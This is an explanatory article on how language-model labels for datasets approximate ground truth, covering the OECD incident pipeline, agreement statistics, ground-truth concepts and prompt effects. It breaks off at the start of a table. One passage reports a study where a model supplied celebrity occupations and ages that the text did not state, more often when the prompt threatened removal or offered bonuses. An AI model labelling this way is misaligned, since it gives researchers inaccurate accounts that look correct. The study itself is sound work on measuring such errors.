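# Dataset labels made with language models: why they approximate ground truth, and how to validate and describe them

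## What a labelling pipeline is and how agreement is measured

A label is the category that a dataset records for one item, such as "hazard" for a news story, "in favour" for a tweet, or "correct" for a chatbot's answer. Labels let people count and compare material that they could otherwise only read. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, treat labelling as measurement in the ordinary sense, a function that turns something complicated into something simple enough to analyse by keeping some features and discarding the rest. People used to label items mostly by reading them. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have used large language models instead. These programs learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, so when given a news story and an instruction, they can continue the text with the name of a category.

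A labelling pipeline is all the steps from the raw item to the stored label. It includes prompts, software and people as well as models.

### From a news report to a stored category

In an invented example, a delivery robot swerves into a cycle lane and a cyclist falls. One newspaper reports a broken wrist, while two others report only that the robots keep nearly hitting people. How would this become a row in a database of AI incidents?

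The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a real labelling pipeline. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, fills this public database from the news. The raw text comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags. The pipeline first labels events, using a short summary of each, rather than individual articles.

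The next part is the codebook, the written definitions and rules for when each category applies. The codebook in this example has three categories. An event is an "incident" if an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm of a listed kind, such as injury or damage to property. It is a "hazard" if it could plausibly have led to such harm, and otherwise it is "unrelated". Codebooks can be much more detailed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces one for rating how specific a student's study goal is, with an example at each level. Preparing for "the tutorial" scores 0, preparing for Friday's tutorial by reading all the materials scores 1, and the same goal with the five assigned articles spelled out scores 2.

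The prompt gives the model the codebook. It usually has two parts, which Fang and colleagues call the system prompt and the user prompt. The system prompt contains the context, the task and the answer format, and the user prompt contains the item to be labelled. In the OECD's pipeline, a small, cheap model (GPT-4o mini) first discards events that look unrelated, and a larger one (GPT-4o) classifies the rest. These are OpenAI models from 2024, and the OECD may have replaced them since.

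The model returns text, which might be the single word "incident" or a paragraph that mentions both "incident" and "hazard". To produce a label, software has to parse this text into one permitted category. Many pipelines now restrict the answer to a fixed format, or schema. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, where they used a model to extract from research papers how human labelling had been organised. They still had to merge variants such as "Cohen kappa", "Cohen's K" and the bare Greek letter into one category before scoring the results. Researchers often don't report this step. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 27 papers in leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments, and only 4 of them reported how the model's text was converted into a category or number.

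Post-processing is everything done to an answer before it is stored, including parsing. The OECD's pipeline does much more than parse. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common category among its articles. Suppose the summary of the robot story mentions the broken wrist, and the model's first answer is "incident". If the models then classify the two vaguer articles as hazards, the vote overturns that answer and the database stores "hazard". Another model (o3-mini) uses three of the articles to write a title, a summary and other fields such as severity and country. Finally, the software looks for duplicates. It represents each summary as a list of numbers, finds the ten existing entries with the closest numbers, and has o3-mini decide whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD says roughly 1,000 AI events a day go in and about 10 incidents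 or hazards come out, though the same document elsewhere gives 30 a day.

When merging articles, the pipeline attaches them to an event for only four days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that newspapers often return to an incident months or years later, and that this window is therefore likely to split single incidents across several entries.

In the OECD's description, no person decides on individual events, so "hazard" here is a model label, meaning one that a language model assigned with no human decision on that item. If an editor had looked at the suggestion and confirmed or changed it, "hazard" would be a model-assisted label.

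Other pipelines arrange the same parts differently. *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset of AI incidents from the news, groups articles into incidents before classifying them. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models vote on each incident, choosing among twenty categories and "out of scope". *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted reports. The tool queries a Claude model twice per incident. The first call summarises the incident and classifies the harm. The second rates its severity from the structured facts alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to errors. The tool also stores a short justification with each classification. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) records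 the provider, the prompt version, the rule for retrying failed requests and the parser checks.

### From trained coders to language models

Before language models, researchers with a codebook got human labels mainly from trained coders and crowd workers. Trained coders, typically research assistants, were good but expensive. Crowd workers do small tasks for small payments on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Projects often had coders label a small set to serve as the standard and crowd workers label most of the data.

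Neither scales to millions of texts, so researchers also automated labelling. The oldest automated method used rules, such as a dictionary of words that signal each category; content dictionaries go back to the 1960s. Supervised classification later became the standard. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* describes how annotators label a subsample and a classification algorithm trained on those labels handles the rest. Every new category needed a new batch of hand labels. The OECD's monitor used what the organisation calls traditional machine learning until November 2024.

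The turning point came with *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of which the researchers' assistants had labelled for an earlier study. The tasks included labelling relevance, topic, framing and stance on a US internet law. The researchers gave the assistants' codebook, unchanged, to MTurk workers and to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), with no examples or extra training. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, around a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

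"Accuracy" here means matching the trained assistants' labels, measured only on texts where two assistants had agreed with each other. On the yes-or-no question of whether a text was relevant, accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% depending on the dataset. The paper also reported how often two labellers in the same group gave the same label, which was 56% of the time for crowd workers and 79% for the assistants. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% or 97% of the time, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed, but these figures measure the model's consistency with itself rather than agreement between two people.

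A larger test from the same year was less favourable. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, ran 13 models on 25 benchmarks and found that on classification the models did not beat the best classifiers trained for the task. They recommended adding models to human labelling teams. But unlike training a classifier, prompting a model does not require hand-labelled data first, and this probably did more to spread the method than any accuracy figure. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models in computational social science and found that only 8 argued against it.

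How common the practice is in 2026 varies by field. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), 69% said they never used language models for cleaning or analysing data. In flagship social science journals, the practice was still unusual up to September 2025. Desai and colleagues went through 2,143 papers to find their 27, of which 25 used models to label data. The practice is much more common in AI research. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models. The share in which a language model does some of the scoring rose from 25.8% in the first eight months of 2024 to 40.3% in the same months of 2026, while the share with human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. These percentages are also based on model labels, because Wang had a model code the papers. Wang checked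 a sample for whether each paper belonged in the collection, but not for whether the codes were right. The rise in model scoring remains under an assumed error of up to 5% at each end of the comparison, but errors of that size could account for the smaller fall in human judging.

Labelling has also become more automated. In 2023 the researcher wrote the codebook and the model applied it. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), one Claude model proposed categories from 350 documents, a second consolidated them into a codebook, and the first then coded 61,772 statements. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), people supplied a starting set of codes and some memos on what to look for, and Claude Opus 5 did the coding. Honnibal (2026), in *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, describes an AI coding agent that sends text to several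 small models, combines their answers statistically, writes correction rules and passes the doubtful cases to a person, who spends 10 to 20 minutes on them. He reports that on two small datasets this produced 50–60% fewer errors than a leading commercial model alone, though his company sells the software.

### Accuracy and agreement

Checking a pipeline means comparing its labels with others. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 news events and found 100 incidents among them. Their labels are the reference labels, the standard in this comparison, whether or not they are correct. (What would make them correct is a harder matter.) The pipeline's labels for the same events, in made-up numbers, fall out like this:

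| | Reference: incident | Reference: not an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: incident | 80 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) |
| Pipeline: not an incident | 20 false negatives (FN) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items where the two labels match | (TP + TN) / all | 94% |
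| Precision | share of the pipeline's "incidents" that are incidents in the reference | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% |
| Recall | share of the reference's incidents that the pipeline found | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Specificity | share of the reference's non-incidents that the pipeline left out | TN / (TN + FP) | 96% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.73 |

The 94% figure overstates how well this pipeline works, because a program that always stored "not an incident" would reach 90% without finding any incidents. Precision, recall and F1 avoid this problem because they don't count true negatives, which are plentiful whenever a category is rare. With more than two categories, one computes these measures for each category and, if a single number is needed, averages them.

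All this presumes that one side is the standard. Between two people of equal standing there is only agreement, and its simplest form, the percentage of matching labels, has the same weakness as accuracy: two labellers who both use one category nearly all the time will match often, whatever they are reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed share of matches and $p_e$ for the share to expect if each labeller kept their own rate of using each category but handed the labels out at random. Then

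$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two raters each answer "yes" on 90% of items and agree on 85%. By chance they would both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of items and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is this low because the raters rarely agree on "no". Out of 200 items, they agree on "yes" for 165 and on "no" for 5, and they split on the other 30. At least one of them therefore said "no" to 35 items, but they agreed on only 5 of those. If each had said yes half the time, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Because kappa depends on how common the categories are, kappas from different datasets should be compared with care.

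When categories have an order, as severity ratings do, a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used it to compare two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. On the Landis and Koch scale, a conventional way to describe kappa values in words, those are "fair" (0.21–0.40) and "moderate" (0.41–0.60); the 0.17 above would be "slight". Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but also handles more than two labellers and missing data. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report an alpha of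 0.606 between their best model and the labels their team settled on after discussion, against 0.585 between individual people.

Researchers do not always make the correction. The social scientists whose papers Desai and colleagues examined mostly compared model and reference labels by raw percentage or by correlation. None of these measures has a standard pass mark, and how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that the field has no established criterion for whether an F1 of 0.6, for example, is good enough to replace human labellers.

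### What people do with labels

One use of the labels is to count events or test hypotheses, for example to find how many incidents occurred this year or whether one group's posts are more hostile than another's. The labels then go into a table or a regression, and errors matter when they change the total or the comparison. The imaginary pipeline above is 94% accurate, but it counts 120 incidents where the reference has 100.

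Labels also serve as training data for other models. Honnibal's workflow exists partly to produce such data, because large commercial models cost too much for many everyday workloads and a small model trained on good labels can replace them. Some tasks need better labels than others. *Taurus* (2026), an automated system for marking up CT scans, produces annotations for about a dollar per case in model costs, but its developers still want experts to adjudicate them before anyone uses them for training.

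The remaining use of labels is to score models. A benchmark either compares a model's answer with a stored reference label or has a second model judge the answer directly, and that verdict is also a label. When a label is wrong, a model that answered correctly loses a point, and a model that made the same mistake as the labeller may gain one.

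## What "ground truth" means for a label

Calling a label wrong assumes that there is a right one, which in machine learning is usually called "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant information from direct measurement on the ground. For example, if a satellite image suggested that a field was wheat, someone would go and check. Machine learning researchers often use the term without any such check. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, define ground truth as the assumed correct labels used to train and evaluate models. The field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines it as the value of the target variable for a labelled item, and adds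 that this value need not match the real world.

In this usage, labels are ground truth when people treat them as correct for some purpose and score other labels against them, regardless of who or what produced them. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) summarizes the purely operational view as "whatever labelers label", and observes that machine-made ground truth can pass as reliable largely because a big technology firm backs it.

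Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with this one.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | labels that people treat as correct for a given purpose |
| Reference label | the label that serves as the standard in one comparison, correct or not |
| Gold standard | reference labels from the most trusted method available, usually careful human labelling |
| Silver label | a label from a cheaper or automatic method, standing in for a gold one |
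| Pseudo-label | a label that a trained model assigned and that people then use as if it had come with the data |

"Gold", "silver" and "pseudo" describe where a label came from, while "ground truth" and "reference" describe how it is used, so a pseudo-label can also be ground truth. Even a gold label is only good relative to the alternatives. Its equivalent in medical testing is the reference standard, which *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* defines as the best available method for detecting a condition, and that method may still be poor. The reference can also be another model's output. *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.84% accuracy for a system that labels software issue reports, but a second language model judged whether the labels were accurate.

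Changing the ground truth can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Högberg and colleagues describe a project in which a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. When the investigators regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on whether someone choosing a landing site for a rover needs all 14 distinctions.

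### Facts, rules and judgements

Some categories refer to a fact that people can check without consulting any labels, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Yet one mushroom dataset, popular in machine learning for decades, takes its labels from a field guide that listed some species as of unknown edibility. The dataset labels these species "poisonous" and doesn't record which they were, as Högberg and colleagues point out. If some of them are harmless, a model that correctly classifies them as harmless is marked wrong.

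Even an independent check needs rules for what counts as a finding. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* scored chest X-ray reports against a CT scan of the same patient from the same day. CT gives a much better view, but the reviewers still needed cut-offs. They counted a nodule if it was at least 4 mm, and considered a heart enlarged if it took up more than half the width of the chest.

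Other categories are defined by a codebook or protocol. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives an example from ACE, a project on extracting relations from text. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky comes somewhere "to get away from the chaos in" the nation's capital. The project's guidelines treat geographic relations as static, so the correct label is that she is located in the capital. Under those guidelines, an annotator who reads the sentence in the ordinary way and answers that she is not located there is wrong.

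A label can correctly follow its definition and still be factually wrong. Researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from before and after the impact. Under that definition, a crater that formed last year in a place nobody had photographed before is correctly labelled "not fresh".

Competent people disagree on some judgements. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of someone who asks a friend whether everything is ok and hears, "I'm just mad at my agent". Several answers are plausible when annotators are asked whether that reply means yes or no. A better codebook settles some of these cases, but not all. Aroyo and Welty had annotators decide whether a medical sentence about a contrast agent and a skin disease expressed "cause" or "side effect". "Cause" required that the drug be sufficient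 for the disease, while "side effect" required only that the disease might follow. Even experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed.

One label often combines a fact, a codebook rule and a judgement. In the case of the delivery robot that swerved into a cycle lane, whether the cyclist broke a wrist is a question of fact. The codebook determines whether a broken wrist is a listed kind of harm. Whether the robots' near misses "could plausibly" have led to harm is a judgement.

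### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty argue that the usual responses to disagreement between labellers, training them better or taking a vote, throw away information. They asked a crowd of workers how antibiotics and typhus were related in two sentences. In the first, antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". In the second, antibiotics were in short supply during the war and people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, and the answers were split between "treats" and "prevents". The split shows that the second sentence is a poor example of either relation, which a single label would have hidden. They suggest keeping the count of each answer for every sentence, and found that these distributions stabilized at about 15 workers.

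Using medical experts did not remove the problem. They agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and they tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that a sentence did not express.

Plank calls plausible differences of this kind human label variation, to separate them from errors such as slips of attention. She cites work that found plausible variation in at least a fifth of its data. Her main request is to publish each annotator's labels, not only the majority vote. She accepts that a single truth makes sense where people overwhelmingly agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird. She also accepts that telling error from variation in a given dataset is still an open problem.

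Disagreement between labelers can be informative even when there is a correct answer. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of two public X-ray collections. They disagreed with each other on 47 images. On 40 of these, one radiologist accepted the dataset's label, while the other saw no abnormality or could not make it out. Each patient either had the condition or did not, so at most one radiologist was right, but the disagreement still shows that the image is hard to read.

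Many uses of labels still need one answer. Someone counting events has to put each one in a category, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, make this case for management research, where the aim is to measure a concept under one precise definition. They favour prescriptive guidelines, which tell labellers which interpretation to use, over descriptive ones, under which labellers give their own views. When they refined their guidelines over several rounds of discussion, kappa between model and human labels rose by 0.1 to 0.5 across six tasks.

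Aroyo and Welty had already objected to this kind of gain. In their experience, more detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force people to make choices they don't believe in. I think both views can be right, depending on the category. If a researcher has defined a concept, the guidelines settle what it means, and an odd result like the Lewinsky sentence is acceptable for the sake of consistency. But if the question is whether ordinary readers find a comment insulting, guidelines that decide the close cases change the question.

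Needing one answer per item is also a weak reason to store only one, because a majority vote can be computed from the individual labels but not the other way around. The one answer could also be a proportion, such as "60% of readers found this insulting."

Aroyo and Welty go too far in the other direction when they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their evidence comes from people interpreting sentences, but some labels, such as whether a mushroom is edible, are true or false regardless of how annotators vote.

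### Truth as the outcome of a protocol

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines an item's true label, for subjective tasks, as the one that the target adjudication protocol would assign to it. Adjudication means settling a disagreement between labellers, by discussion or by an expert's decision. The paper considers projects in which a classifier scores every item, people label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates some of that sample.

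The word "would" extends the definition to items that no expert has seen. Suppose two coders disagree about the robot event, and the protocol sends such cases to a senior editor, who reads every article and applies the codebook. The true label is whatever she would decide, even if she never reviews the event. A label from a coder or a model is an error if it differs from that decision. This defines "error" without any claim about what a hazard really is, and it provides a target for the statistical correction that Chew and Williams propose.

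They assume that wherever adjudication took place, its result equals the true label. This follows almost directly from their definition. But experts are not always consistent. Högberg and colleagues note that the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. If the editor would say "hazard" on Monday and "incident" on Friday, "the label she would assign" has no single value. The protocol then has to specify more, for example that three editors vote.

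Chew and Williams say that claiming more than this requires the additional assumption that the protocol itself captures the concept in question (measurement validity). Without that assumption, a study can estimate how many comments a certain panel would call toxic, but not how many are toxic in any sense beyond the panel's view. More adjudication won't test the assumption, because it only produces more labels from the same protocol. If the panel is systematically too lenient towards one kind of insult, the definition makes that leniency part of the ground truth. Testing the assumption takes evidence from outside the protocol, such as how the people who received the comments reacted.

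### From scan to report to label

CT-RATE is a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans from 21,304 patients, each with a radiologist's written report. Labels mark each of 18 abnormalities, such as emphysema or fluid around the lungs, as present or absent. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* describes how the dataset's creators extracted these labels from the reports with a fine-tuned text encoder, a small language model trained for the task, rather than having a radiologist label each scan.

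*Integrating clinical indications and patient demographics for multilabel abnormality classification*, which trained a model on these labels, calls them pseudo-labels. But researchers also use them as the standard for scoring models. *RadAgent* (2026) presents an AI agent that interprets chest CT scans, and describes F1 on these labels as the most established measure in studies that use CT-RATE. To compute it, researchers run the same classifier on the agent's report and compare its output with the labels it extracted from the radiologist's report. The score therefore relies on the scan as a proxy for the lungs, the radiologist's report as a proxy for the scan, and the label as a proxy for the report.

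The best evidence on the step from image to report comes from X-rays. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) used 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled each image by majority vote, and another radiologist labelled the summary section of the report without seeing the image. Average kappa between the image and report labels over eight conditions was between 0.312 and 0.430, depending on how findings described as uncertain in the report were counted.

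Some of this gap came from the instructions. The report labeller had to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader ones blank, while the image labellers marked every condition separately. But much of it came from what reports are for. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image showed an enlarged heart and the report label was negative. One reason is that doctors in intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. In other cases, the report label was positive and the image label was negative. A report might say that fluid had "decreased" because its writer had seen earlier images, while a radiologist with only the latest image saw too little fluid to mark. Neither label is simply the truth, since the writer of the report knew more about the patient and the image labellers answered the question of what the image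 showed.

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found a similar gap in 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 24% of them, the report counted as normal but reviewers of the image found something abnormal, and in another 20% the reverse was true. These rates may not hold for CT, which shows more than an X-ray, but radiologists probably also leave out of CT reports what doesn't matter to the reader.

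Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, tested the last step, from report to label. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label 24,434 CT-RATE reports for the same 18 abnormalities. They instructed it to count possible or suspected findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent, and not to infer anything from general medical knowledge. Its labels matched the published ones on 96.4% of 439,812 instances, with a kappa of 0.884.

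About a third of the nearly 16,000 disagreements concern lymphadenopathy (abnormally enlarged lymph nodes), where agreement was 79.4% and kappa only 0.309. Every other category had a kappa above 0.8. Radiologists often mention small lymph nodes that are not enlarged enough to matter, and in some of the published labels, any mention seems to have counted as lymphadenopathy. Much of this disagreement is therefore about what the category means, and Yamagishi and colleagues suggest more explicit criteria for it.

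A radiology fellow checked samples of the cases where GPT-5.4 and the published labels disagreed, using the report text to judge which was right, and a board-certified radiologist reviewed the fellow's decisions. The samples had equal numbers of cases where only GPT-5.4 had marked the abnormality as present and cases where only the published label had.

| Sample of disagreements | Sided with GPT-5.4 | Sided with the published label | Accepted both |
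|---|---|---|---|
| General (17 categories) | 72 | 25 | 3 |
| Lymphadenopathy | 91 | 8 | 1 |

The radiologists favored the model's label in 72 of 97 general disagreements (74%) and 91 of 99 disagreements on lymphadenopathy (92%), excluding four cases where they accepted both labels. In those four, one label was "present" and the other "absent", so the report apparently supported either reading.

The 74% and 92% figures come from samples that contain only disagreements, so they don't measure the model's overall accuracy. The samples leave out the much larger number of easy cases where both sets of labels were right, and any cases where both were wrong. The relevant test of overall accuracy is a random sample of 100 reports that the radiologists labelled from scratch. On that sample, the published labels had an average F1 of 93.8%, GPT-5.4 had 95.1%, and a majority vote of GPT-5.4 and two other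 models had 96.0%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the sample doesn't establish that the model is better overall. The case for the new labels rests mainly on lymphadenopathy.

The labels describe the reports. The radiologists who settled the disagreements did not look at the scans, and Yamagishi and colleagues state that their labels are not ground truth for the images. If a radiologist left an enlarged lymph node out of the report, the correct label in this study is "absent", and a model that finds the node on the scan is marked wrong.

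### Two bad arguments about human and model labels

The common argument that a model must be wrong when its label differs from the human label assumes that the item has only one correct label and that the human label is correct.

There is one correct label for a mushroom, and usually for a category that a codebook defines well. There may not be one for the friend who is mad at an agent. A human label is correct by definition if it comes from the protocol that defines the truth, as in Chew and Williams. Otherwise, its correctness needs evidence. The trained assistants in the ChatGPT study by Gilardi and colleagues gave the same label 79% of the time. If every text had one correct label, at least one of two assistants was wrong on the other 21%, so their average error rate was at least 10.5%. CT-RATE is less relevant to whether human labels are correct than it looks, because its published labels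 came from a classifier, not from people.

A weaker version of the argument does work: a disagreement counts against the model to the extent that the human is more reliable. Suppose there are two categories, the model errs at rate $m$, the human errs at rate $h$, and their errors are independent. When their labels differ, exactly one of them is wrong, and the probability that it is the model is

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h) + h(1-m)}$$

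If the model mislabels 10% of items and the human 2%, the model is wrong in 84% of their disagreements. If the model mislabels 5% and the human 10%, the model is wrong in only 32%. When the two error rates are equal, the model is wrong in half.

Noise in human labels doesn't show that model labels are just as good. The noise can be disagreement among competent people, which is real information that a single model label leaves out. Human labels also often contain mistakes, but that doesn't show how many mistakes the model makes.

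Cheng and colleagues distinguish how often a model matches the truth, which nobody observes, from how often it matches the human labels. If the human labels are wrong on a share $e$ of items, these two rates can differ by at most $e$. Errors in the human labels make the model's true accuracy harder to know, but they don't raise it. For example, if a model matches human labels 85% of the time, and those labels are wrong 10% of the time, the model's true accuracy is between 75% and 95%. The model could be more accurate than the humans or much less accurate.

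The argument also assumes that equal error rates make labels equally good, but that depends on where the errors fall. Lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) is one of 18 categories in CT-RATE, so a pipeline could label it badly and still have a high overall score. Doctors use enlarged lymph nodes to judge how far lung cancer has spread, and the overall score would be of little use to someone studying that.

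## How each step between text and stored label changes the result

### The list of categories

Some labelling errors arise before the model reads any text, because the codebook fixes which answers the model can give. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) checked 200 sites from an existing dataset of government websites. The dataset's own definition required a site to be on a domain that a national government registers and uses, and only 138 of the sites (69%) met it. The site of the Louisiana Egg Commission, which a state department runs, was one of those that did not. The researchers wrote a new definition that covered any body a government controls but required the site to serve citizens. Of the same 200 sites, 183 (92%) met the new definition, although the stored labels had not changed.

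The label a model gives a text can also depend on which other categories are in the prompt and in what order. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) uses a codebook on political violence in Pakistan that has separate categories for assassinations and assassinations by drone. If the model is asked about one category at a time, it may well label a drone strike as an assassination, because the prompt leaves out the category that fits better. Even when the prompt included the full list, changing the order of the categories changed some labels for all four models tested, which were small open models from around 2024.

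Most lists of labels end with "other", which in the original Pakistan codebook was for events that fitted nothing else. Models both overused and underused it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a rewrite that allows "other" only when no substantive category fits, such as when a body is found and the report doesn't show who was responsible or whether the killer singled out the victim. Labels for riots also improved, although the riot entry stayed the same, probably because the new "other" entry includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political.

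"Other" means that the text describes something outside the list. A text may also not contain the answer, so the model needs a separate option such as "cannot determine". *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommended one, but models don't always use it. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three current models sentences such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket and country. The instructions allowed only what the text stated or clearly implied, so the correct answer was always "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave that answer. For celebrities, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in an occupation in 17.0% of cases, an age bracket in 14.9% and a country in 6.8%, but it never did so for invented names. Nearly all of these unsupported labels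 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt could make this much worse. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed raised the rate for occupations by 8.7 percentage points, and a promised bonus for every specific answer raised it by 12.4 points. A reminder that the person might only share a name with a famous person reduced the rate to zero, but it also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious elsewhere. Its accuracy on gender, which the pronouns indicated, fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Replacing names with a placeholder also reduced the rate to zero, without this side effect.

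### One label or several

A codebook also sets how many labels an item can have. A sports magazine's website belongs under both "sports" and "news", and if the codebook allows only one label, the dataset loses the other. When it allows several, researchers often measure agreement by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels that appear in both the model's answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the reference has only "sports" and the model answers "sports" and "news", the overlap is 0.5.

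One of Bozzolan and colleagues' datasets, of 3,785 websites in 13 categories, has too few labels because it comes from Curlie, a web directory whose volunteer editors usually file a site under only some of the headings that fit. In an earlier project, crowd workers relabelled 807 Curlie sites and raised the number of labels from 836 to 2,088. Bozzolan and colleagues tried to recover the missing labels without a language model, using rules that matched keywords in the directory's subcategories and site descriptions. They then labelled 150 sites by hand. The automatic labels matched the hand labels exactly for 86 sites (57%) and were correct but incomplete for another 47 (31%).

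The researchers then scored language models against this dataset, and the best one reached an overlap of 0.71. Some of the shortfall must come from the dataset's own labels, because a model loses points when it correctly adds a category they are missing.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to label passages about AI in the annual reports of UK listed companies. On 474 passages that a person had also labelled, the mean overlap was 0.73 for the type of mention (such as adoption, risk or vendor), 0.41 for the type of AI adopted and 0.33 for ten categories of risk. These are three different questions, not one scheme at three levels of detail, so we can't conclude from the scores that finer categories produce worse labels.

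Much of the disagreement comes from labels that the classifier applied but the reference lacks. In the reference, 147 passages are labelled as describing AI adoption. The classifier found 97% of them, but its precision was only 57%, which implies that it applied the label to about 250 passages. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that many of the extra labels in the low-agreement categories are valid and that the annotator overlooked them. That may be true for the risk categories, but it can't fully explain the adoption figures, because about 100 of those labels still counted as wrong after a person had re-examined every disagreement. Counting passages on AI adoption in the annual reports with these labels would therefore give a number that is much too high, whereas counting business websites in the Curlie-based dataset would probably give one that is too low.

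### Prompt, model and randomness

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, given everything in the prompt. Any change in the prompt can shift these probabilities, and if two categories are nearly tied, a small shift can change the label.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured such shifts by repeatedly asking a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Telling the model to answer as the startup's founder instead of as an investor moved the result by 16 percentage points. The difference between the founder and an environmental activist was 85 points. Swapping in synonyms made no detectable difference, but rearranging the clauses of the question moved the result by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. A line saying that Elon Musk backed the plan raised its result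 by 13 points more than the same line with the name of an unknown person, one of the paper's authors.

These large effects may not be typical, because they all come from a single pair of plans, and asking for an activist's view arguably changes the question. *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from four tasks, including toxicity and sentiment, and four models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. Asking for a numerical score instead of a category made all the models less accurate and less likely to give a valid answer. Asking for an explanation could greatly change how often each label occurred. An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), compared 16 prompts per task and found that the effect of a prompt feature depended on the model.

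Cheng and colleagues compare more of these choices using SILICON, a workflow that divides annotation error into four sources and varies one at a time.

| Source of error | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
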